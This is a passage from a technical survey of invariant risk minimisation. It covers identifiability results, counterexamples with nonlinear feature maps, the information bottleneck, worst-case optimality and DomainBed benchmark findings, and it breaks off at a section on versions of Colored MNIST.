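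## Identifiability of nonlinear feature maps

In the theorems for linear maps, each environment adds equations that a misleading feature has to satisfy, and with enough environments no such feature remains. Arjovsky and colleagues tried to extend this argument to neural networks by supposing that each environment's gradient condition removes one degree of freedom from the possible maps Φ. They could not find a nonlinear version of general position that holds for almost all sets of environments, and left the problem open.

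The counting argument fails for unrestricted nonlinear maps because they can take a separate value at every input, whereas a matrix has finitely many entries. Finitely many equations therefore leave infinitely many values free. A linear map's behaviour on a varied enough training set also fixes its behaviour on all other inputs, whereas an unrestricted map can behave differently on inputs unlike the training data, with little effect on the training risks.

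### A map that changes away from the training data

Rosenfeld and colleagues build a counterexample from this freedom. They keep the latent Gaussian model of the previous section, with invariant features z_c and environmental features z_e, but the function f that turns them into an input x can now be any function that loses no information. Around each training mean μ_e, and around −μ_e, they draw a ball of radius σ_e·√(ε·d_e), where ε is a number above 1. The feature map is

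- Φ(x) = (z_c, 0) if z_e lies in one of the balls,
- Φ(x) = (z_c, z_e) if it does not.

The classifier puts the ideal weights on z_c and the weights that ERM would choose on z_e. Inside the balls, the weights on z_e multiply zeros, so the predictor equals the one IRM is meant to find, while outside them it equals the ERM predictor. In the cows and camels example, Φ would return only the animal's shape if the background resembled the training pastures and deserts, and both shape and background for any other landscape.

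In high dimensions the balls contain almost all the training data, because a Gaussian sample nearly always lies at a distance close to σ_e·√d_e from its mean. The share of training inputs outside the balls is at most

p = exp(−d_e · min(ε − 1, (ε − 1)²) / 8).

With 1,000 environmental dimensions, ε = 1.5 and σ_e = 1, samples lie about 31.6 from their mean, the radius is 38.7, and p is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴. We would need tens of trillions of training examples to expect one on which this predictor and the ideal one disagree.

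The gradient penalty is correspondingly small. Only inputs outside the balls contribute to the gradient, so its length is proportional to p and its square to p². For σ_e = 1, the average penalty is at most of the order of

p² · (c·d_e + average of ‖μ_e‖²),

where c depends only on ε. Using z_e on the remaining inputs can also lower the training risk, and that gain shrinks only in proportion to p. With a fixed penalty weight and enough environmental dimensions, the false predictor can therefore score better than the ideal one. Risk extrapolation, which penalises the variance of the training risks, does not help. The error rate can vary between environments by at most p, so its variance is at most p²/4.

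Now suppose that a new environment, also with variance 1, has a mean at distance D from the nearest ball's centre. The squared distance from a new z_e to that centre averages d_e + D², while the ball only reaches squared distances of ε·d_e. So once D² is well above (ε − 1)·d_e, most new inputs fall outside the balls and the classifier uses their environmental features. In the example the threshold is a distance of about 22, and at 32 practically every new input is outside. The theorem itself asks for a larger distance, (√ε + δ)·√d_e, and then bounds the share of new inputs inside the balls by

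q = 2E · exp(−δ²) / (√π · δ),

where E is the number of training environments. This is more cautious than necessary, because the proof overstates the variance of the new inputs in any one direction by a factor of d_e.

The predictor behaves like ERM on such an environment. If the new mean is also a negative combination of the training means, and is large enough for the reversed features to outweigh the invariant ones, the error rate exceeds 97.5% minus q. This error bound assumes that ERM's weights on z_e work reasonably well in every training environment.

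Reversing the correlation between z_e and the label does not by itself cause the failure. If the new mean is −μ_e for some training environment e and the classes are balanced, z_e has the same distribution as in e, and only its relation to the label and the invariant features changes. Nearly all its values therefore fall inside the balls, where the predictor does not use them. The test environment of Colored MNIST is of this kind, since every combination of digit and colour also occurs in training. The argument does not cover a photograph of a cow on a beach if no training photograph shows a beach.

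### How much the counterexample proves

Kamath and colleagues object that the example relies on environments that barely overlap, so that Φ can memorise the training environments. This isn't quite right about the training environments, because their balls may overlap or even coincide, and the assumption about ERM's weights favours training environments that resemble one another. The example relies instead on the gap between the training data and the new environment.

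This version of the objection is partly right. No method, including ERM, can learn from the training distribution alone what an unrestricted function should do where that distribution has almost no mass. So the theorem is more about unrestricted functions in general than about a flaw peculiar to IRM. It still matters for IRM, because Arjovsky and colleagues present extrapolation as IRM's advantage over methods that minimise the largest training risk. In the three-variable model, IRM trained on noise variances 10 and 20 gives a predictor that works for every variance, but this depends on the map being linear.

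Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that IRM works only if the training environments roughly cover the possible ones, and that ERM would then do just as well. I think this conflates two kinds of coverage.

Training data can cover the inputs without covering the relations between inputs and labels. In Colored MNIST, every coloured digit occurs in training, but the link between colour and label is reversed in the test environment. ERM fails in this case, and IRM's constraint provides useful information.

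The theorem proves that such a map exists and scores well, but one can also reasonably doubt that gradient descent would ever find it. A network that ignores the background in training may well continue to ignore it elsewhere. But the architecture and training procedure would then be responsible for the good result, and neither is part of IRM's objective.

### Families of environments

Kamath and colleagues restrict the environments instead of the map. They assume finitely many inputs and labels, and a parameter θ that determines each environment's distribution. In the two-bit model, for instance, θ could be the probability that the colour disagrees with the label. They ask when the training environments identify the invariant predictors of the whole family of environments.

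It is not enough for the distribution to change continuously with θ. In the two-bit model, let the flip probabilities α (for the digit) and β (for the colour) change as θ runs from 0 to 1:

- Up to θ = 1/4, α stays at 0.1 and β rises from 0 to 0.3.
- After that, β stays at 0.3 and α rises from 0.1 to 1.

Suppose we train on every environment with θ below 1/4. The digit is invariant in all of these infinitely many environments, with 0.8·X₁ as the best predictor. At θ = 0.9, however, the digit disagrees with the label 88% of the time.

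Kamath and colleagues prove that if the probability of every input–label pair is analytic in θ, and θ ranges over a connected open set, then almost any two environments identify the invariant predictors of the family. An analytic function equals its power series around every point, so its values on any short interval determine it everywhere. The theorem does not cover the path above, which is not analytic because it has a corner at θ = 1/4.

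With finitely many inputs, a feature map matters only for how it groups them. For a group S, let d_S(θ) be its probability and n_S(θ) the sum of each label times its probability within the group, so that the average label is n_S/d_S. Two environments θ₁ and θ₂ agree on that average exactly when

n_S(θ₁)·d_S(θ₂) − n_S(θ₂)·d_S(θ₁) = 0.

If the average varies anywhere in the family, the left side is an analytic function that is not identically zero, so it vanishes only on a set of measure zero. There are finitely many groups (15 in the two-bit model), and a finite union of sets of measure zero also has measure zero. So almost no pair of environments makes any unstable group look stable.

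There are only finitely many digital photographs of a given size, so the theorem formally applies to them. This is consistent with the counterexample with the balls, because the map there has a tiny but nonzero penalty, and an exact comparison with unlimited data would reject it. The theorem does not bound the size of the differences between environments, and a real dataset could easily be too small to reveal them. Analyticity also excludes unfamiliar inputs, since a probability that is zero throughout an interval of θ must be zero in the whole family. Countries and hospitals have no given parameter θ, so it is hard to know whether the assumption holds for them.

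For infinite input spaces, the proof requires a set of training environments with positive measure, such as every θ in an interval. Kamath and colleagues do not know whether finitely many environments can be enough. Their result for the scalar relaxation has the same requirement even with finitely many inputs, because its maps are real-valued and so form a continuum.

A continuum of maps also explains why two environments are not enough in the linear theorems, even though Gaussian densities are analytic in their means and variances. In the earlier case with environmental means (1, 0) and (0, 2), the direction (1, 1)/√2 looked invariant. If we move the second mean to (0, 3), that direction no longer looks invariant, but (3, 2)/√13 does, with a best coefficient of 1.66 in both environments. Although any fixed direction falsely appears invariant for almost no pair of environments, nearly every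 pair has some direction that does. If the list of maps is finite and fixed before anyone sees the environments, the maps cannot be tuned to the environments in this way.

### Modelling the latent variables

Another approach is to make assumptions about how the inputs arise. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization*, assume that a few latent variables Z generate the input X. Some of them, Z_p, are direct causes of the label Y, and the others may be effects of it or merely correlated with it. The assumptions are:

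- Every latent variable depends on the label, the environment or both.
- The causal graph has no cycles, and no hidden common causes link the latent variables, label, input and environment.
- The input is f(Z) plus independent noise, with the same f and the same noise distribution in every environment.
- Given Z_p, the label does not depend on the environment. A weaker version fixes only the average label.
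- Given the label and the environment e, the density of Z is proportional to Q(Z)·exp(T(Z)·λ(Y, e)).

In the last assumption, T(Z) is a list of k fixed functions of the latent variables, and λ gives their weights, which are the only part that changes with the label and the environment. For a single Gaussian variable z, the functions are z and z², and their weights set the mean and the variance. Lu and colleagues include at least two functions of each latent variable, plus the outputs of a neural network that takes all the latent variables as input. They include the network because causes of the same label usually become dependent once we know the label. For example, if Y = Z₁ + Z₂ and we know Y, a large Z₁ implies a small Z₂. Earlier identifiability results for this kind of model assumed that the latent variables were independent given the label and environment.

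The theorem also requires that f is smooth enough and maps different values of Z to different points, and that the noise meets a technical condition that allows its effect to be removed. Finally, it requires k + 1 combinations of label and environment for which the differences λ₁ − λ₀, …, λ_k − λ₀ form an invertible matrix. The latent variables are then identifiable up to their order and a separate transformation of each.

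To see what the combinations contribute, let z = f⁻¹(x). Without the noise, the log-density of x under combination j is

log Q(z) + T(z)·λ_j − log C_j + log J(x),

where C_j normalises the density and J accounts for the way f stretches space. Subtracting the same expression for combination 0 removes Q and J, which are the same in both. What remains is T(z)·(λ_j − λ₀) minus a constant. If a second model with latent variables ẑ fits the data equally well, it must give the same difference at every x. That makes k linear equations, and solving them gives

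T(z) = A·T̂(ẑ) + c,

where A is an invertible matrix and c is a constant vector. The remaining conditions then reduce A to a form that pairs each recovered variable with a single true one.

The number of combinations can be large. Ten latent variables with two functions each give k = 20, even without counting the network's outputs, so the theorem requires 21 combinations. A two-class label supplies two combinations per environment, so at least 11 environments are needed. A numerical label can supply many more, and Lu and colleagues point out that this step may then need no environment labels.

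### Identification up to a transformation

The data cannot determine the scale on which a latent variable is measured. If one model uses z and another uses z³, with f adjusted to match, both generate the same inputs. "Identified up to an invertible transformation" means every model that fits the data recovers ẑ = h(z) for some invertible h.

Recovering z up to an invertible transformation h is enough for prediction. Because h loses no information, the average label given ẑ equals the average label given z, and the classifier can undo the transformation. If the average label is 3z and we recover ẑ = z³, the classifier should return three times the cube root of ẑ. The same classifier works in a new environment because h depends only on f and the fitted model, and neither changes. It may have to be nonlinear, though, even if the average label is linear in z.

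Mixing the invariant variables among themselves does no harm, but mixing them with environmental variables would prevent us from discarding one group and keeping the other. A set of variables is block-identified if we recover an invertible function of the whole set that depends on no variable outside it.

Lu and colleagues need the stronger, variable-by-variable result because they want to find the causes of the label. Their method, iCaRL, first trains a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks that encode inputs as latent variables and decode them again. It then tests pairs of latent variables and keeps those that become more dependent given the label, as pairs of causes do. A label with a single cause needs a different test. The method then fits a classifier on the causes by ordinary ERM. For an input from a new environment, it searches for the latent values that best explain the input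 under the learned f. Fitting the classifier separately from finding the features avoids IRM's two-level optimisation problem. With unlimited data and under all the assumptions, the resulting predictor has the lowest possible worst-case risk.

The experiments show how much depends on the assumption of unlimited data. In one, the label equalled its cause exactly, and a random neural network turned the cause and a noisy effect into ten inputs. The effect's noise level was 0.2 and 2 in training and 100 in the test. The mean squared test error was 221 for ERM, 150 for IRM and 28 for iCaRL. When an ordinary autoencoder replaced the identifiable one in iCaRL, the error rose to 1,175. Identifiability helped, but the label had a variance of 1, so always predicting zero would have given an error of about 1. A noise level of 100 produces inputs far outside the training range, where the data hardly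 constrain the networks, much as in the counterexample with the balls.

On Colored MNIST, iCaRL classified 68.8% of the test images correctly, compared with 62.8% for IRM and 71.4% for ERM on greyscale images. This is a good result, but the theorem does not explain it. For a model with ten latent variables, the theorem requires at least 21 combinations of environment and class, and the two training environments and two classes supply only four.

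### Recovering only the stable block

Prediction needs only a block of the latent variables, so later work often does not try to identify all of them. *Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle* (2024) proves that encoders block-identify every invariant block if they keep the relevant property constant and retain enough information. The latent variables that change are generally not identifiable without a further assumption, such as independence. This matters little for IRM, which is meant to discard those variables.

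The number of environments needed depends on how they differ. Ahuja, Mansouri and Wang (2023), in *Multi-Domain Causal Representation Learning via Weak Distributional Invariances*, work with unlabelled data and assume that the inputs are a noiseless polynomial function of the latent variables. An autoencoder with a polynomial decoder then recovers all the latent variables up to an invertible affine map. To separate the stable ones, the method requires some of its outputs to have the same distribution in every environment. This works if each new environment changes the noise of exactly one unstable variable, each unstable variable's noise changes in at least one environment, and no unstable variable influences a stable one.

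If each environment instead changes the noise of two unstable variables, one of them chosen at random, the guarantee becomes much more expensive. With d latent variables and a permitted failure probability δ, each unstable variable needs more than

log(d/δ) / log(1/(1 − 1/(2d)))

such interventions. For d = 10 and δ = 0.05, that is 104 for each variable.

Two newer results allow other kinds of change. *Should Bias be Eliminated?* (2025) assumes that the latent variables are independent given the label and the environment, and that the distribution of the stable ones given the label is the same in every environment. With n_b unstable variables, it needs n_b + 1 environments that change them in linearly independent ways, and two environments that differ enough to reveal any mixing of stable and unstable variables. *What Makes a Representation Good for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction?* (2026)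 requires a reference environment and two more for each unstable variable. It recovers the noise terms behind the stable variables up to a linear map and a shift.

The table compares the minimum numbers for ten latent variables, four of them unstable.

| Source | What must stay the same | Environments |
|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | Relation between the label and its causes | 11 with a two-class label |
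| Ahuja and colleagues, one change at a time | Distribution of the stable variables | 5 |
| Ahuja and colleagues, two changes at a time | Distribution of the stable variables | about 420 |
| *Should Bias be Eliminated?* | Distribution of the stable variables given the label | 5 |
| *What Makes a Representation Good for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction?* | Noise behind the stable variables | 9 |

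Recovering the causal graph as well requires more environments. *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (2026) cites a 2024 result that needs at least 2n + m + 1 environments to find which of n latent variables are directly linked, where m is the number of links. A chain of three variables has two links, so it needs at least nine environments. The 2026 paper also recovers the direction of the links, using more environments and assuming that the mechanisms behind the latent variables change sufficiently between environments.

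The smaller numbers in the table depend on a stricter notion of stability than IRM's. A method that looks for stable distributions, like iterative feature matching, would reject the true cause in the three-variable model, even though that cause's relation to the label is the one IRM is meant to keep. Lu and colleagues' assumptions allow the distribution of the causes to change, but require a more detailed model and more environments.

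The approaches also differ in how they can use target data. The method of Ahuja and colleagues uses no labels, so unlabelled target inputs could serve as another environment. Lu and colleagues use target inputs only at prediction time. Both methods assume that the same function f generates the source and target inputs. A camera that switches to infrared at night breaks this assumption, even if the animals and their surroundings are the same.

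## Invariant predictors that still fail on new environments

Even when the training environments identify all the invariant predictors, the one with the lowest training risk may do badly in a new environment. Invariance fixes the average label for each feature value, but the risk also depends on how often each value occurs.

### Two invariant predictors with different worst cases

Kamath and colleagues construct an example in which the label is −1 or 1 and two independent inputs take the values −1, 0 and 1. X₁ takes each value with probability 1/3 in every environment. The distribution of X₂ depends on a parameter θ between −1/6 and 1/3. X₂ is 0 with probability 1/3 + 2θ, and −1 or 1 with probability 1/3 − θ each. For every θ, the average label is 0.3·X₁ given X₁ alone and 0.3·X₂ given X₂ alone, so both are invariant predictors.

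X₂ behaves like a medical test that sometimes comes back inconclusive. A positive or negative result means the same thing in every hospital, but some hospitals get many more inconclusive results than others.

If the loss is half the squared error, a predictor 0.3·X of this kind has an average loss of ½(1 − 0.09·E[X²]), which is 0.47 for X₁ and 0.47 + 0.09θ for X₂.

| θ | Share of cases with X₂ = 0 | Loss of 0.3·X₁ | Loss of 0.3·X₂ |
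|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 13% | 0.470 | 0.461 |
| −0.05 | 23% | 0.470 | 0.466 |
| 0 | 33% | 0.470 | 0.470 |
| 0.3 | 93% | 0.470 | 0.497 |

If θ is negative in every training environment, IRM selects 0.3·X₂. As θ approaches 1/3, the loss of that predictor approaches 0.5, the same loss as always predicting zero.

More training environments with negative θ would not change the choice, and the failure is unrelated to identifiability. The average label given both inputs contains an extra term that varies with θ, so a map that keeps both inputs is not invariant. Kamath and colleagues checked by computer all 511 groups of the nine possible combinations of input values. The average label was the same for every θ in 37 groups, and it was nonzero in only six of those. So every invariant predictor uses at most one of the two inputs, and almost any two environments are enough to identify the full set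 of invariant predictors.

A stricter definition of invariance, requiring the joint distribution of features and label to be the same in every environment, would exclude 0.3·X₂ because it would force the risk to be the same too. Kamath and colleagues consider this too strict, because no feature map can satisfy it when label frequencies differ between environments. Risk extrapolation would also favour 0.3·X₁ here, but we saw that it fails when label noise varies. And if θ stays negative in the target, 0.3·X₂ is the better predictor. So the right criterion depends on which environments are possible, and we can't determine that from the training data.

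### Unseen feature values in classification

A target environment may also contain feature values that never occurred in training. *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues, 2021) proves that linear regression can cope with this but linear classification can't. In its classification model, the label is 1 if w\*·Z ≥ 0 and 0 otherwise, where Z contains the invariant features. Random noise then flips the label with probability q, which is below one half and the same in every environment. An invertible matrix mixes Z with the environmental features to produce the input.

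Suppose there are two invariant features, z₁ and z₂, and the true rule gives label 1 when z₁ ≥ 0. In training, z₁ is always between 1 and 2 or between −2 and −1, and z₂ is between −1 and 1. The rule "label 1 when z₁ + 0.5·z₂ ≥ 0" then agrees with the true rule on every training example, because 0.5·z₂ is too small to change the sign. But at z₁ = 1 and z₂ = −3, the true rule gives 1 and the second rule gives 0. A new environment could consist entirely of such points, and a learner that picked the second rule would err there with probability 1 − q.

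If the label were a number equal to z₁ plus noise, the same training inputs would be enough to show that it depends on z₁ and not z₂, since the average label would not change with z₂. A class label only indicates which side of the boundary a point is on, so if no training points lie near the boundary, we can tilt it slightly without changing any training label.

Ahuja and colleagues prove that if the invariant features in training are bounded and there is a gap between them and the true boundary, every deterministic algorithm returns a predictor whose error rate is above q in some environment that follows the model. Adding environments of the same kind does not help. The problem does not arise in the Gaussian model of Rosenfeld and colleagues, where every feature value is possible in every environment.

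A guarantee for classification therefore needs support overlap, which means that every value of the invariant features that occurs in a new environment must also occur in some training environment. The frequencies may differ, as in the coverage condition discussed earlier for distribution matching.

### Fully and partially informative features

Support overlap for the invariant features still leaves open what a classifier does with the environmental ones. The answer depends on whether these contain anything about the label that the invariant features lack. Ahuja and colleagues distinguish two cases:

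- The invariant features are fully informative if, in every environment, the label is independent of the input once we know the invariant features.
- They are partially informative if, in at least one environment, the rest of the input tells us something more about the label.

In the original Colored MNIST, the digit is only partially informative. The colour follows the final label, after the random flips, so it contains information about the flips that the digit can't provide. If the colour followed the digit instead, the digit would be fully informative. Ahuja and colleagues expect most human-labelled datasets to be like this second case, since people label a picture of an animal by looking at the animal. An exception is when the picture is blurred and the annotator may rely on the background.

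IRM's constraint does not rule out environmental features when the invariant features are fully informative about the label. In that case, the average label given the whole input equals the average label given the invariant features, which is the same in every environment. The map that keeps the entire input is therefore invariant, and the best predictor on the pooled data already satisfies the constraint.

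A two-feature example makes this concrete. Let x₁ be the animal (0 for a camel, 1 for a cow), equally often each, and let the label equal x₁. The background x₂ agrees with the animal with probability p, which is above one half and varies between environments. Consider classifiers that answer "cow" when

w₁(x₁ − ½) + w₂(x₂ − ½) ≥ 0.

Every classifier with w₁ > |w₂| makes no errors in any of these environments, so they all satisfy IRM's constraint when we measure risk by the error rate. Adding environments with other values of p, even infinitely many, would not rule out any of these classifiers.

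The choice is harmless as long as the background only takes the values 0 and 1. But if a new environment contains a much greener landscape, with x₂ = 3, the classifier with w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0.5 gives a camel a score of −0.5 + 1.25 = 0.75 and misclassifies it as a cow. Only a classifier with w₂ = 0 classifies correctly against every possible background.

Ahuja and colleagues prove the general version for fully informative features that overlap in support and have a gap around the boundary. ERM and IRM both succeed if training also covers every combination of invariant and environmental features that can occur later, even if they use the environmental features, but both fail if new environments contain unseen values of those features.

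### How the information bottleneck removes environmental features

The information bottleneck is a principle for choosing features: keep what helps to predict the label and compress everything else. Ahuja and colleagues measure compression by entropy, which is roughly the number of bits needed to record the features. In the example with the animal and the background, let p = 0.9:

| Features kept | Entropy | Training error |
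|---|---|---|
| Animal and background | 1.47 bits | 0% |
| Animal only | 1 bit | 0% |
| Background only | 1 bit | 10% |

Among the maps that allow zero error, the one that keeps only the animal has the lowest entropy. Keeping the background as well adds 0.47 bits and does not improve the predictions.

The same thing happens with continuous features. Suppose the environmental features are a linear function of the invariant features Z plus independent noise W, which is bounded and has mean zero. The score of any linear classifier then has the form

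v·Z + u·W,

where u contains the weights on the environmental features. If the classifier makes no avoidable errors in training, its score has the right sign for every value of W. The sign therefore stays right when we replace W by its average, which is zero. So the score v·Z classifies the training data equally well, and it has lower entropy because adding independent noise raises entropy. A classifier with u ≠ 0 can never be the minimiser. And since training covers all the values of Z that occur later, v·Z is also right in new environments.

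The bottleneck can remove the wrong features when used without IRM's constraint. Suppose the label is the exclusive-or of two fair bits, flipped with probability 0.25, and an environmental bit copies the final label with an error rate of 0.1 in one environment and 0.2 in another. The environmental bit predicts the label better than the two fair bits do and takes one bit to record instead of two, so the bottleneck would favour it. IRM's constraint excludes it because its error rate differs between the environments.

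Ahuja and colleagues therefore combine the two. They choose the predictor with the lowest output entropy among those that satisfy IRM's constraint and keep the average risk below a threshold. The table shows which methods have a guarantee on new environments in the linear models they study. The rows for classification assume that the invariant features overlap in support, and the guarantees for IRM with partially informative features also need enough environments that differ sufficiently.

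| Task | Invariant features | Training covers the environmental features? | ERM | IRM | ERM with bottleneck | IRM with bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | fully informative | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Classification | fully informative | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| Classification | partially informative | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| Classification | partially informative | no | no | no | no | yes |
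| Regression | fully informative | not needed | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Regression | partially informative | not needed | no | yes | no | yes |

Only the combined method has a guarantee in every row, so Ahuja and colleagues recommend it when nobody knows which case applies.

Entropy is hard to optimise, so the practical version adds the variance of the output to IRMv1's objective. This works in the two-feature example. At p = 0.9, the classifiers with weights (1, 0) and (1.5, 0.5) both have a smallest absolute score of 0.5, but the variance of the score is 0.25 for the first and 0.925 for the second.

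The penalty also speeds up learning. In this example, gradient descent on ERM's objective would also reduce the background's relative weight to zero, but very slowly. Ahuja and colleagues calculate that by the time the penalised version has reduced the ratio of the two weights to 0.001, the ratio under ERM is still at least 0.09.

Their experiments support the role of the bottleneck better than they support the combined method. On the linear version of the cows and camels problem, where the invariant features are fully informative, these were the test error rates:

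| Training environments | ERM | IRM | ERM with bottleneck | IRM with bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 42% | 45% | 0% | 0% |
| 6 | 37% | 46% | 2% | 43% |

With six environments, the combined method lost nearly all of its advantage. Giving the bottleneck more weight could in principle have restored that advantage, but this requires a good way to set two penalties at once.

On a ten-class version of Colored MNIST where the colour follows the digit, the bottleneck raised ERM's accuracy from 60% to 72%. A network trained on randomly coloured digits reached 99%, so most of the gap remained. One training environment coloured a tenth of its digits at random, which gave it every combination of digit and colour, so a lack of support overlap can't explain the remaining gap. Slow learning from rare combinations seems a more likely cause.

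On the original Colored MNIST, the combined method reached 68% and IRM 67%, but only when Ahuja and colleagues tuned the penalties on data from the test environment. When they tuned on training data, all four methods scored between 16% and 19%.

### When IRM does minimise worst-case risk

There is also a positive result for nonlinear feature maps. Toyota and Fukumizu (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Optimality of Invariant Risk Minimization*, split the input into two parts, x₁ and x₂, and consider every joint distribution in which the label has a given distribution conditional on x₁. Everything else may change, including the relation between x₂ and the label. They require the whole distribution of the label given the features to be the same in every environment, and they let Φ and w be any continuous functions. Under squared loss, every exact solution of the IRM programme then minimises the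 worst-case risk if four conditions hold:

- The feature maps that are invariant in training are also invariant in all environments.
- The training environments together cover all possible values of x₁.
- Φ returns at least as many numbers as x₁ contains.
- The density of the label given x₁ is continuous.

The first of the proof's two main steps shows that the best predictor on x₁ alone has the lowest possible worst-case risk. For any environment, we can build a second one with the same joint distribution of x₁ and the label but with x₂ drawn independently of both. Because x₂ is useless there, no predictor does better than the best predictor on x₁, whose risk is the same in both environments.

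The second step shows that an invariant map can't depend on x₂. Suppose Φ gives different outputs for two values of x₂ at the same x₁. We can build one environment where the first value appears exactly when the label lies in some chosen range, and another where it appears exactly when the label lies outside that range. The same feature value then implies that the label is inside the range in one environment and outside it in the other, so Φ is not invariant.

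IRM therefore chooses only among functions of x₁. Because training covers all values of x₁ and the functions are continuous, the lowest training risk identifies the best one.

This also explains why the three-valued example is possible. Its environments all keep the relation between X₂ and the label fixed, so two different inputs remain invariant. Toyota and Fukumizu's set contains environments that break every relation with the label except that of x₁, and the training environments must vary enough to reveal this.

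For cross-entropy, the theorem replaces continuity of the density with the condition that at least two labels have positive probability at every x₁. If x₁ determined the label, the map that keeps the whole input would be invariant in every environment, and the second step would fail. The theorem therefore excludes clear photographs whose labels are certain. Noisy labels are not enough by themselves, because if x₁ is fully informative in all the training environments, the whole input still appears invariant there, which violates the first condition.

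Toyota and Fukumizu acknowledge that nobody has found general requirements on the training environments that guarantee the first condition in their setting. Their theorem also assumes an exact solution to the IRM programme, so it does not cover IRMv1. It treats the invariant features as a fixed part of the input, whereas an animal's shape in an image is a complicated function of all the pixels.

### The cost of invariance

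The predictor with the lowest worst-case risk can be a poor choice for the environment where it is used. Gu and colleagues illustrate this with photographs of cows and camels. Suppose the animal appears against its usual background in a share r of photographs, and r is 95% in one training environment and 70% in the other. An invariant predictor ignores the background, which is right if r might fall to 0% but wastes information if r stays above 50%.

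As a numerical example, suppose the label is −1 or 1 with equal probability, and the animal's shape agrees with the label 80% of the time, independently of the background given the label. The table compares the mean squared errors of three linear predictors. The middle one comes from Gu and colleagues' weighted-penalty estimator, with penalty strength γ. In this example, the penalty's weight for instability is 0 for shape and 0.25 for background.

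| Predictor | Weights (shape; background) | r = 95% | r = 70% | r = 50% | r = 0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant | 0.60; 0 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Penalised, γ = 0.8 | 0.50; 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.57 | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| Pooled least squares | 0.41; 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.92 | 1.66 |

If r is 95% in the target, using the invariant predictor more than doubles the error. If r is 0%, pooled least squares has a much higher error than always predicting zero, which has an error of 1. At 70%, the intermediate predictor has a lower error than either extreme. In this example, a predictor with some small positive weight on the background has a lower error than the invariant predictor whenever r is above 50%.

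The intermediate predictors also optimise for a worst case, but over a smaller set of distributions. Gu and colleagues show that for each γ, the estimator maximises the worst-case reduction in squared error, compared with predicting zero, over all distributions that meet two conditions. The covariances among the inputs must match those in the pooled data, and each input's covariance with the label must differ from its pooled value by at most γ times that input's charge.

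In the example, the pooled covariance between background and label is 0.65. With γ = 0.8, the estimator allows this covariance to range from 0.45 to 0.85 but keeps the covariance between shape and label fixed. The estimator drops the background when γ reaches about 1.66. The range then includes 0.234, the covariance the background would have if it added nothing to shape as a predictor of the label.

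Choosing γ therefore means deciding how far the target may differ from the training data. Gu and colleagues choose it by the error in a separate validation environment. In the example, a validation environment with r = 70% would give a γ of about 0.76, and one with r = 50% or less would give the invariant predictor. How well this choice works depends on how closely the validation environment resembles the target.

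## What experiments have found

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, two of IRM's inventors, ran the study that did most to lower expectations of it. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) compared ERM with IRM and seven other methods for predicting in unseen environments. Their software, DomainBed, covers seven image datasets, including Colored MNIST, rotated digits, camera-trap photographs, and PACS, which shows the same kinds of object in photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. Each environment in a dataset serves in turn as the target while the others supply the training data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried 20 random settings for every method and target and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in all.

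Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that ERM beat the best published results on the four datasets where they compared them. On PACS, for example, it reached 85.7% accuracy, compared with a previous best of 84.5%. They suspect this was due to a larger network, stronger data augmentation (such as random crops and colour changes) and careful tuning, and they accept that some rival methods might improve with the same changes. When every method had these advantages, none beat ERM's average accuracy by more than one percentage point.

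The table gives the accuracy in the target domain under three rules for choosing the settings. The averages for the other six datasets can be calculated from the published figures.

| Rule for choosing settings | Colored MNIST (ERM; IRM) | Other six datasets (ERM; IRM) | All seven (ERM; IRM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on held-back source data | 52.0%; 51.8% | 69.5%; 68.4% | 67.0%; 66.0% |
| Accuracy on a left-out source environment | 34.2%; 36.3% | 68.7%; 67.3% | 63.8%; 62.9% |
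| Accuracy on target data | 58.5%; 70.2% | 70.7%; 69.0% | 68.9%; 69.2% |

IRM had a clear advantage only on Colored MNIST, and only when the target data guided the choice of settings.

### Choosing settings without target data

Training with IRM requires choosing a penalty weight λ, normally without labelled data from the target. The usual method is to hold back part of the data from each source environment and keep the model that predicts it best. But the held-back data contain the same spurious correlations as the rest. With the original colour rates of Colored MNIST, a classifier that uses only colour scores 85% on such data, while one that recognises digits perfectly scores 75%. A penalty that reduces reliance on colour therefore lowers the validation score, so this method favours settings for which the penalty has little effect. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization*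 (2022) describes this pattern in training runs, where the checkpoints with high validation accuracy did badly in the target.

The second rule leaves out one source environment at a time, trains on the rest and tests on the one left out. This is closer to the real task because it measures transfer to a new environment. It can't help much on Colored MNIST, though, which has only two source environments, so each trial model trains on just one. Every feature map is invariant across a single environment, so the trial can't measure how well a given λ enforces invariance. Across the whole benchmark, this rule also gave lower accuracy than selecting with held-back source data.

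The third rule uses labelled target data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz allowed each method up to 20 evaluations on the target data, without early stopping, and they do not regard the results as a valid benchmark. They recommend that anyone who proposes a method also specify how to choose its settings. IRM has no such rule that works reliably without target data, which seems a more serious problem than the one-point difference in the averages.

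### How much of DomainBed tests invariance

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that Colored MNIST is the only one of the seven datasets in which the environment affects the relation between image and label. In the others, the environment changes how the images look but probably gives little information about which label belongs to which image.

Even on Colored MNIST, only one of the three target environments contains the reversal that misleads ERM. When the target is the environment where colour and label disagree 90% of the time, the colour rule is right 10% of the time. When it is either of the other two, the training data include the reversed environment, and colour is nearly useless in the pooled data, so the best rule is to read the digit, which is right 75% of the time. These accuracies average (75 + 75 + 10)/3, or 53.3%, and all nine methods scored between 51.5% and 52.0% when their settings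 were chosen using held-back data from the training environments.

A perfectly invariant predictor would gain 65 points on that one target. This gain would add only about three points to the average over three targets and seven datasets, so the overall average could hardly have shown a large advantage for IRM. DomainBed is good evidence that IRM does not help with ordinary changes of style or scenery, but much weaker evidence about reversed correlations. Yoshida and Slavakis write that empirical studies "consistently" find IRM's variants no better than well-tuned ERM, but DomainBed is the study they cite for this.

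### Four versions of Colored MNIST

Ahuja and colleagues, in their work on sample sizes, built versions of Colored MNIST that differ in why the colour is related to the label:

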